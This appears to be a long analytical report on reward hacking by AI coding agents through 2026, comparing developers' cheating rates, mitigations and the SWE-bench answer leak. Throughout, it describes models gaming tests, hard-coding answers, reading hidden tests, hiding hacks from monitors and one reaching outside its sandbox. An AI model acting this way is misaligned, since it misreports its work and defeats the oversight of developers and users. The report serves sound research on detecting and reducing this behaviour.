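Only the September evaluation gave Anthropic more than a few weeks to respond. It concerned a competitor's model, and Anthropic was about to release one with the same fault. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which METR later found at least five hacks, came out within about six weeks of o1-preview. That was probably too soon for Anthropic to have acted on a published warning. It also left little time for Claude to have learned the behaviour from o1-preview's outputs, so the behaviour more likely arose separately in the two models. METR did not report how many runs it searched, so the five hacks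 are not enough to estimate how common the behaviour was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A private warning could have reached either company sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement dates only from March 2025, after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a few weeks before OpenAI released o3. Staff may have talked informally before then, but no public record shows that they did.

The dates give little support to the idea that either OpenAI or Anthropic ignored a lesson from the other. Each company had seen its own models reward hack during training, so a competitor's warning would mainly have added that other developers had the same problem.

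### Warnings from 2016 and 2020

Both companies had known about the general problem for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, listed reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and another author, John Schulman, was a co-founder of OpenAI.

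In April 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind discussed a collection of real cases in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*. Rogero describes several of them, including a boat in a racing game that drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race, and a robot claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a person watching would think the claw had grasped it.

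Developers had certainly been warned about reward hacking in general, but it is less clear how much that warning should count. METR points out that the boat's software did not know what a race was, so people could put its behaviour down to a lack of understanding. Someone who thought of reward hacking that way might have expected it to fade as models got better at understanding what people wanted. It did not fade in o3, which could say that its plan went against the user's intention and still carry it out. The older examples did not show that a model would hack its reward despite understanding what the user wanted.

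They did, however, give developers reason to take some ordinary precautions. A developer can keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach and hold back some of the tests, so that code written to pass only the visible ones will fail. Neither idea was new in 2025, but developers lacked evidence that such precautions would work across the huge number of tasks they were generating by machine, many with loopholes that nobody had noticed. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the approach of Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025 included repeatedly patching the test environments as new hacks appeared, which removes only known loopholes.

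A general warning is therefore enough to fault a developer that never checked its agents for hacking, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both checked. Such a warning is not enough to fault a developer that found hacking and could not remove it all.

### Why graded tasks produce hacking at any developer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Other developers then adopted the approach and expanded the range of tasks. Such training can spread a hack quickly.

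In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and cheats in 10 of them. Cheating passes 80% of the time and honest work passes 40% of the time, so 8 cheats and 36 honest attempts pass. If training makes the next round resemble the attempts that passed, cheats will make up 8 of every 44 attempts, or 18%. The odds of cheating double with each round, so the share then rises to 31%, 47% and, after four rounds, 64%, although nobody at the company wanted the agent to cheat.

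Biologists use the *Price equation* to describe how selection changes a population in this way. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait over one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, *w* is the attempt's reward, and a bar marks an average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to earn more. In the first round of the example, the covariance is 0.036 and the average reward is 0.44, so the share of cheats rises by about 0.08, from 10% to 18%.

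*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation closely tracked a small simulated learner, though real training is more complicated. The reward depended only on how good an action was, but another trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that never appeared in any action could not spread, so training can't reinforce a reward hack unless the agent stumbles on it at least occasionally. A developer that removes every hack from an agent's early behaviour might delay the problem, but one successful hack could start it again.

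In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, present a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They describe it mathematically and test it on language models. Such a framework explains how hacking can spread within one company's training, but not how often it will. That depends on the tasks, how easily the agent finds a hack, and how much more often hacks pass than honest work.

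Experiments with deliberate loopholes show the same process. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four small games, each with a different flaw, such as a score that the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

#### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

Outsiders can't retrain o3 or Claude without reinforcement learning to see whether the hacking would go away. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to such a test by comparing four pairs of openly released models. In each pair, developers made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning. The pairs came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the French company Mistral, and the US nonprofit Ai2.

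Each model faced up to eight situations in which it could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a programming problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer. In another, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In all four pairs, the second model exploited such opportunities more often, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% on coding tasks and by 43% on the others.

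These increases are relative to the first model's rate. Where the rate rose by 170%, the first model was already gaming 37% as often as the second, and where it rose by 32%, 76% as often. Reinforcement learning made gaming much more common, but the first models already did it. Part of the rise also reflects ability, since some of the first models were too weak to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

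Ai2's Olmo 3 had the smallest rise. Before its reinforcement learning, Ai2 had trained it to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, which were the second models in two of the other pairs. Olmo 3 may therefore have copied some of its gaming from them before reinforcement learning began. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether training had taught the models particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

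#### How o3 changed during training

OpenAI gave researchers access to versions of o3 that were saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning and had received no safety training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used these versions to test whether o3 was becoming a *reward-seeker*, a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

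A model that follows the user's preferences and one that follows the grader's behave identically when those preferences match, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore made the preferences conflict. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference between their code showed whose preference they followed.

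The documents described only what people or graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers also tested the method on three models whose aims they knew, having trained one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's aim.

In the most striking test, o3 had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high for the late version when it read that finishing tasks was rewarded, and about twice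 as high for the early version.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 also sided increasingly with the grader on harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its preferences changed comparatively little during training. General obedience to whatever the documents described would not produce that pattern.

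Training a model to hack also made its behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader. In a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack, these beliefs shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original. Højmark and colleagues experimented only on OpenAI's models, but they list signs of the same tendency in other developers' models. For example, early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their output to it.

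This is good evidence that o3's training encouraged it to pay attention to its grader, though the released model was trained further and may have behaved differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that an Olmo 3 model gamed its tasks more often after reinforcement learning, so a model can apparently learn to exploit loopholes without becoming more attentive to what its grader rewards.

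The amount and variety of training may explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, though nobody has yet shown this. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick may work on only one kind of test, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on almost any task.

The starting model also affects how often reward hacking appears. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on two open models that learned from examples of exploits. When researchers asked them to look for new exploits, both found about 35%. Without that request, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. A shared training method can therefore explain why hacking appears at several companies, even if its frequency differs among them.

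### A hard problem or an accepted risk

METR suspected that reward hacking persists because it is hard to solve. A less charitable explanation is that the developers knew some of their tasks were exploitable and trained on them anyway, because the models still became better at programming.

Several facts fit the second explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had both seen hacking during training by the time they published their findings in February and March, and both released models that still hacked. Good tasks are also expensive. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. A company that threw out every task with a suspected loophole would lose some useful tasks too.

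Developers also got different results from broadly similar methods. In the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 exploited its tasks most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. This gap suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make frequent reward hacking unavoidable. Something in how Anthropic built its models probably helped, though outsiders can't tell whether it was cleaner tasks, other training or the choice of starting model.

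Some critics blame choices made at one company. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* suggests that contradictory pressures in OpenAI's training made o3 adversarial, but presents this as speculation. Even if it is right, it could explain only why o3 hacked more than other models, not why Anthropic's models also engaged in reward hacking.

METR's explanation also has support. Penalising detected hacks, the most obvious remedy, may only teach a model to hide them. In October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues were still testing an alternative, and only on small models, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. METR itself left open the simpler possibility that more training in following people's intentions, across more varied tasks, might be enough.

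The two explanations can overlap. A developer with a very large number of machine-generated tasks can be certain that some contain loopholes without knowing which ones, so it can hardly avoid knowingly training on exploitable tasks. But if staff had found a particular hack and could have repaired the task, continuing to reward that hack would be a failure to act on the company's own warning, regardless of what competitors had published. Showing this would require the dates when staff first recorded the hack and last trained on the unrepaired task. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such dates for the models it released in early 2025.

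## Reward hacking after fixes were published, mid-2025 to December 2026

After METR's report of June 2025, no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of reward hacking in coding agents. Models released in 2026 came out at least half a year later, so whether their reward hacking shows failed learning depends mainly on whether a workable fix existed.

Anthropic reported large reductions in reward hacking with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. Other work since then has focused on test environments that are harder to exploit and on *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that the hack is allowed.

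### Anthropic's reductions in Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While training them, it studied the hacks it had seen in the older model, used the results to choose its mitigations, and tracked hacking in its training environments. Hard-coding of expected answers fell by an average of 67% in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the Lean community's chat archive. Anthropic's separate measurements varied more:

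| Rate of reward hacking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone coding tasks, found by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same tasks, found by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no special instruction | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hack | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| One training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
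| Another training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The measured improvement is much larger with the classifier than with the hidden tests. For Opus 4, the rate fell by about 80% on the classifier and 43% on the hidden tests. Either the classifier missed some hacks in the new models, or some honest but faulty solutions also failed the hidden tests.

Anthropic had created the impossible tasks by planting a bug in a test or leaving out software that the program needed. In one task, a test required an integral to equal 0.153, but the correct value is about 0.843. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a special case to return the wrong number, even when the user had asked it to report faulty tests and not to hard-code anything. Opus 4 also wrote a special case when the user hadn't made that request, but it told the user about it. When the user had made the request, Opus 4 reported the error and left the test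 failing.

In September 2025 Anthropic corrected the results for the instruction, changing the reported rate from 5% to 19% for Opus 4 and from 10% to 7% for Sonnet 4. The corrected card still reports that the instruction reduced the rate more than ninefold for Opus 4, but the new figures give a reduction of less than threefold. Another developer that had read only the original card would have overestimated how well the instruction worked on Opus 4.

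Competitors could still learn from the card that a developer could make hacking much rarer within a few months. But Anthropic changed many things between the two generations, so they couldn't tell from the comparison which change was responsible.

Progress on impossible tasks then slowed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both from 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of them, according to All Things How, a technology site. An instruction not to hack reduced this to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives 37.5% without the instruction and 20% with it. Anthropic may have changed the tasks since 2025, and the samples may also be small. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per rate. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts.

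Anthropic knew its own fixes better than any competitor could, but about a year later its models still cheated on roughly four in ten tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Ignorance of the fixes can't explain this result. Such tasks are a harsh test, but the result suggests that part of the problem remained unsolved.

### Test environments that are harder to exploit

A developer can also harden its test environments, for instance by protecting the scoring program or cutting off internet access. In 2026, researchers published evidence on how well this works for current agents.

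In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from several developers multi-step tasks that required software tools. The tasks contained natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with a function used in scoring. Hardening the environment reduced exploits by 87.7%. If the same reduction applied to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which exploited 13.9% of its tasks, its rate would fall to under 2%. Together with the Qwen Team's results, this gave developers good evidence by mid-2026 that a fix was available for many specific hacks.

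Finding loopholes has also become easier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, collected past hacks, sorted the flaws behind them into eight recurring patterns and built BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for such flaws. Most of the ten benchmarks they audited could be exploited for near-perfect scores. Developers could use the same approach on their own training tasks, so the difficulty of inspecting thousands of machine-made tasks by hand is a weaker excuse than it was in early 2025.

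Hardening is limited because agents look for other exploits. Rogero describes several examples. When the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts code, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In 2026 OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. OpenAI noticed after a crash in early July, repaired the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to use the system. Thaman also found that some models that did not hack on standard tasks started again on harder versions. A developer that has closed every loophole in its current tasks will probably have to repeat the work when it makes harder ones.

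The published record shows that the Qwen Team hardened its training environments and that OpenAI patched some of its own, but it contains less about Google and xAI. There is better evidence about a related precaution, checking whether high test scores came from cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed technical reports from seven developers. None of the four that tested their models' cybersecurity skills (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic did check Opus 4.7's software engineering tests for cheating and excluded the cheated attempts from its scores. It did not apply the same check to its cybersecurity tests, although it was already using the remedy and did not need a competitor's warning to learn of it.

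### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that the instructions in a training task affect what the model learns from it. If a user asks for working code and the model is rewarded for rigging the tests, it learns to go against the user's wishes. If the instructions say that rigging the tests is fine, the model is following them when it does so, and the reward strengthens hacking when it is allowed. The developer then leaves that permission out when it releases the model.

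In October 2025, *Inoculation Prompting* tested this on Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, using training examples that were all reward hacks. Training with an added instruction to hack produced a model that solved more problems correctly and hacked less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model also did better than before the training. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the content of the instruction matters. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, a later paper, cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt during training.

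*Countdown-Code* trained two small models by reinforcement learning with an instruction that pointed to the loophole. The models exploited it in nearly 100% of attempts during training, but almost never after the instruction was removed. A possible drawback is that a model that takes the loophole almost every time gets little practice at solving the problem honestly.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Rogero, they found that a model that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better, though they recommended it only as one protection among several.

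The method's main weakness is that the behaviour can return when a prompt reminds the model of its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, showed this with other kinds of bad behaviour. Without a special prompt, one set of inoculated models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 2% of the time, while models without inoculation did so 11% of the time. With some prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. These models had also learned from data that led them to identify as Hitler. They never did so without a prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the researchers repeated the prompt used in training.

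Even harmless or opposite instructions can act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one produced by the training prompt. Similarity between these states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. This might help a developer find dangerous prompts before release, but a coding agent receives such varied requests that some will resemble "make the tests pass however you can".

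*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) says that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting, the company's own remedy, to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites a finding by Wong and colleagues that the method only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. METR's results for Opus 4.6 support this finding. In early 2026, METR found that the model tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Google or xAI have used the method in their main models. If they haven't, that would be weak evidence of failed learning, because the method has not clearly made hacking rare in large models.

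### How rates differ between developers

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models from different developers. For each model, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

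| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models whose developers had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

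The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true order of the best few models in the table is uncertain. The gap between 4% and 50%, however, is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than rigging scores. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That was careless and possibly harmful, but it is quite different from tampering with a test.

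Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Rates this far apart are further evidence that a shared training method does not determine how often models hack. Google made both the model with a rate of 8.0% and the one with a rate of 62.8%, so a developer's knowledge doesn't determine the rate either. The nearly eightfold difference comes from something about the individual models or from what Google did between the two.

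#### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a much narrower range in July 2026. In its tasks, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of text while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task.

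*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's tests of five models, with 475 runs each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in 9.1% and 7.8%. AISI considers these rates lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

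In one test, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The episode shows that an agent may act outside its test environment when a task has no honest solution.

AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. It also noted that others had reported this behaviour more than a year earlier, and took its persistence as a sign that removing it "may not be easy". METR had drawn a similar inference in June 2025. It is somewhat stronger now because developers have had another year to work on the problem, but it still depends on their having tried hard.

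#### Twenty-two models under three sets of instructions

Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, also used flag-finding tasks, but they varied the instructions. They ran 22 models from seven developers once on each of 23 tasks under three conditions. In one, the instructions didn't mention cheating. In another, they told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look up the answer. In the strictest, they listed the forbidden actions and warned that using any of them meant automatic failure.

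Without either instruction, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks, and 21 of the 22 models did so at least once. The milder instruction cut the rate to 18.6% and the strict one to 8.5%. The share of tasks they solved honestly rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the milder instruction and 34.4% with the strict one, probably because some models that would have cheated early had to attempt the problem instead.

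The averages by developer look very different from Gray Swan's:

| Developer | Cheating with no rule | Milder instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.2% | 19.6% | 6.5% |
| xAI | 37.0% | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| OpenAI | 33.3% | 17.4% | 8.7% |
| Alibaba | 32.6% | 23.9% | 12.0% |
| Zhipu | 30.4% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Google | 21.7% | 41.3% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek | 17.4% | 8.7% | 1.4% |

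Anthropic's models cheated most when no rule forbade it. Nearly all of this cheating was searching the web for a published solution. It is debatable whether that counts as cheating when the test's developer has supplied a search tool and set no limits, and a customer with a real problem might want the agent to look up the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 65.2% of tasks without a rule and on none with the strict rule. It seems to have needed an explicit rule, which is a milder fault than ignoring one.

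Some of the other changes in the table are unreliable. The milder-instruction figure for xAI covers only one model, because the other hardly attempted the tasks. Google's rise to 41.3% came mainly from unusually long sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, and was no longer statistically significant after correction. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

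The instructions also changed how models cheated. Attempts that involved web searches fell from 161 with no rule to 25 under the strict rule, while attempts to read the answer from the testing system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this only under the strict rule. In seven cases a model mentioned the strict rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Any developer could build a strict instruction into its coding product at almost no cost. In October 2025, ImpossibleBench, a set of altered coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, showed an even larger effect. Kouremetis and colleagues recount that stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%. METR had tried brief instructions on o3 a few months earlier with little success, and Anthropic's longer one had no effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More specific wording and better-trained models probably both contributed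 to the improvement. By 2026 an instruction was a partial fix that worked for most models, though eight of the 22 models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest wording.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

Researchers disagree about how capability affects reward hacking. Rogero compares several studies. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, except for Claude models. The coding company Cursor found the same tendency, except in OpenAI's GPT models. On SpecBench, a set of long programming projects published in May 2026, more capable models hacked less. AISI and Dreadnode found no consistent relation.

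The design of the tasks may account for much of the disagreement. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it also solves more tasks honestly and so has less reason to look for them. Two invented models show how these effects can pull in opposite directions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved honestly | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of a hack when stuck | 40% | 70% |
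| Hacking on ordinary tasks | 70% × 40% = 28% | 20% × 70% = 14% |
| Hacking on impossible tasks | 40% | 70% |

The stronger model hacks half as often as the weaker one on ordinary tasks, but nearly twice as often on impossible ones. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be solved honestly, so the benchmark measures what models do when stuck. On SpecBench, a model that programs better can finish more of the work honestly. This would explain why the two benchmarks give opposite results, but nobody has tested this by running the same models on possible and impossible versions of the SpecBench tasks.

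Ability alone can't explain the exceptions. Claude models broke the pattern in one study and GPT models in another, so a developer's training choices apparently matter too. Thaman also found large differences between developers, and the newest Claude models had a reward hacking rate of 0%. However, those models had no internet access, so they couldn't run the web searches that gave Anthropic the highest rate in Dreadnode's tests.

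### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, Rogero writes, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, R&D World reported.

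Sol's cheating made its abilities almost impossible to measure. METR normally estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. The estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheated runs, according to *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* in The Decoder. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

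In Gray Swan's report of 17 November, less than five months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model tested. OpenAI may have found a very effective remedy in between, but the difference may also come from the tasks, which were not the same as METR's. Sol's results show how much the choice of tasks matters. Its rate was the highest METR had seen, yet in AISI's tests it fell between those of two older OpenAI models. Running Sol and Astra on both METR's and Gray Swan's tasks would show how much of the improvement is real.

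If most of it is, OpenAI had solved reward hacking in Gray Swan's scenarios by November 2026. That wouldn't mean every developer had, because competitors can't copy a remedy that OpenAI hasn't explained.

### What else could explain the differences

Newer models may simply be better. This fits Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, at 14.1% and 4.1%, and for Google's move from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4. It doesn't explain why Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, since Gray Swan dates its reports on them only six days apart. It also doesn't fit Dreadnode's tests without a rule, where the cheating rate rose with each version, from 30.4% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43.5% for 4.7 and 65.2% for 4.8.

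Dreadnode's results give little support to the idea that Gemini 3.8 Flash's size explains its reward hacking. Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster models, and size could matter because smaller models get stuck more often and may receive less careful training. But although Gemini 3 Flash cheated on 7 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 3, that difference is within the range of chance. The clearest difference between a larger and a smaller model goes the other way, with GPT-5.4 cheating on 13 tasks and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, on 5.

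The amount of reinforcement learning could matter too. Thaman associates this training with more hacking, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same in their pairs of open models. But more training is not enough by itself. When EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on small open models, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for exploits. The large developers don't publish comparable figures for how much reinforcement learning each model received, so outsiders can't check whether Grok 4.7 had more than Astra.

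Results depend heavily on the choice of test. Anthropic has some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's comparison but the highest average in Dreadnode's. A ranking from a single benchmark is therefore poor evidence of which company has learned most, especially as testers define cheating differently.

Most worryingly, some models may have become better at hiding their hacks. A developer could cause this unintentionally by penalising every hack its monitor catches. Testers already know that their checks miss some cheating. Dreadnode's automatic judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so Kouremetis and colleagues added a text search and human review. In AISI's experiments, models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

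METR saw the openness of Sol's cheating as a good sign, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found that Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

Better measurement can reduce this doubt but not remove it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching hacks in programming tasks and found that an AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, while hidden tests added little. Subtle cases are harder to judge. Tasks that cannot be completed honestly avoid this problem, because any pass must be a hack, however well disguised. A very low hacking rate on such tasks would support Astra's 0.8%, unless Astra recognised the tasks as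 tests and hacked less than usual. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so a model is at least unlikely to have seen them in training.

### The case against Google and xAI

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the strongest candidates for failed learning. Neither was in Dreadnode's July 2026 study, which included Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both probably appeared around the middle of 2026 or later. If so, their developers had about a year to respond to METR's report and the Claude 4 card. Methods for hardening tasks were available for at least part of that time, and competitors' models cheated far less in the same scenarios.

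The main uncertainty about Google is when its own fix became available. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, so the company evidently changed something. If it had the fix before it finished training Gemini 3.8 Flash and left it out to save money or time, that would be a decision about priorities. If the fix came later, Google may have learned reasonably quickly and still had an old model on the market.

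xAI's record is longer. Grok 4 had exploited its tasks more often than any other model in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, and Grok 4.7 was still cheating in half of Gray Swan's runs. Grok models do not all behave alike, though. Under Dreadnode's strict instruction, Grok 4.20 tried to cheat on 10 of 23 tasks and Grok 4.3 on only one. xAI had thus released at least one model that mostly obeyed an explicit rule, which makes the later result harder to blame on an unsolved problem. But Gray Swan's scenarios may not have stated the rules as plainly, and a model can obey a clear prohibition while still taking any shortcut that nobody has mentioned.

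## Coding tests that contained their own answers

SWE-bench, a 2023 test of coding agents, consists of 2,294 problems that were reported in 12 public Python projects and later fixed. As in the Qwen Team's training tasks, the agent gets a copy of the project from just before the fix and has to write its own fix, which must pass the tests that came with the real one. Developers often report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. Until September 2025, some of the project copies contained the real fix, and models from several developers found it.

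The shared cause was a flaw in the test, and removing it took little work. This makes it easier than usual to tell who could have learned from the first warning.

### How the later fix stayed within reach

Programmers keep a project's history in Git, which stores a snapshot of the files at each change. To make a task, SWE-bench's scripts downloaded a project with its complete history, set the files back to a date before the fix, and removed the link to the online original. But Git keeps the later snapshots until a clean-up removes them, so an agent that searched the history could find the fix and copy it.

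The projects are public, so the fix is usually on the internet as well. It may even be elsewhere on the same computer. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, reports that models also copied working code from leftover build files and a duplicate source folder.

Training tasks built from public projects can also contain their own answers. When they do, training rewards an agent for finding the answer, so the agent may learn to look for answers in other tasks too.

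### From a possible flaw to a known one

In July 2025, an engineer at Epoch AI who was repackaging SWE-bench's tasks noticed that a sophisticated model might be able to reach a project's history from after the fix. The engineer thought a model should see the project's earlier history, as a human programmer would, but not the later history. The engineer considered this unlikely to be a problem yet.

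In September, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, posted examples of tests that contained their own answers on SWE-bench's public page. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was working on a bug in the testing tool pytest. It searched the project's history, found that a later version had fixed the bug, and began applying the same fix.

SWE-bench's maintainers replied that they had tried to hide the later history, but their code had not removed all of it. They rebuilt the tasks without it and did some more cleaning in early 2026. They believed only recent models had used the flaw, and only in a small share of runs, but they had searched quickly and had no automatic way to check old runs.

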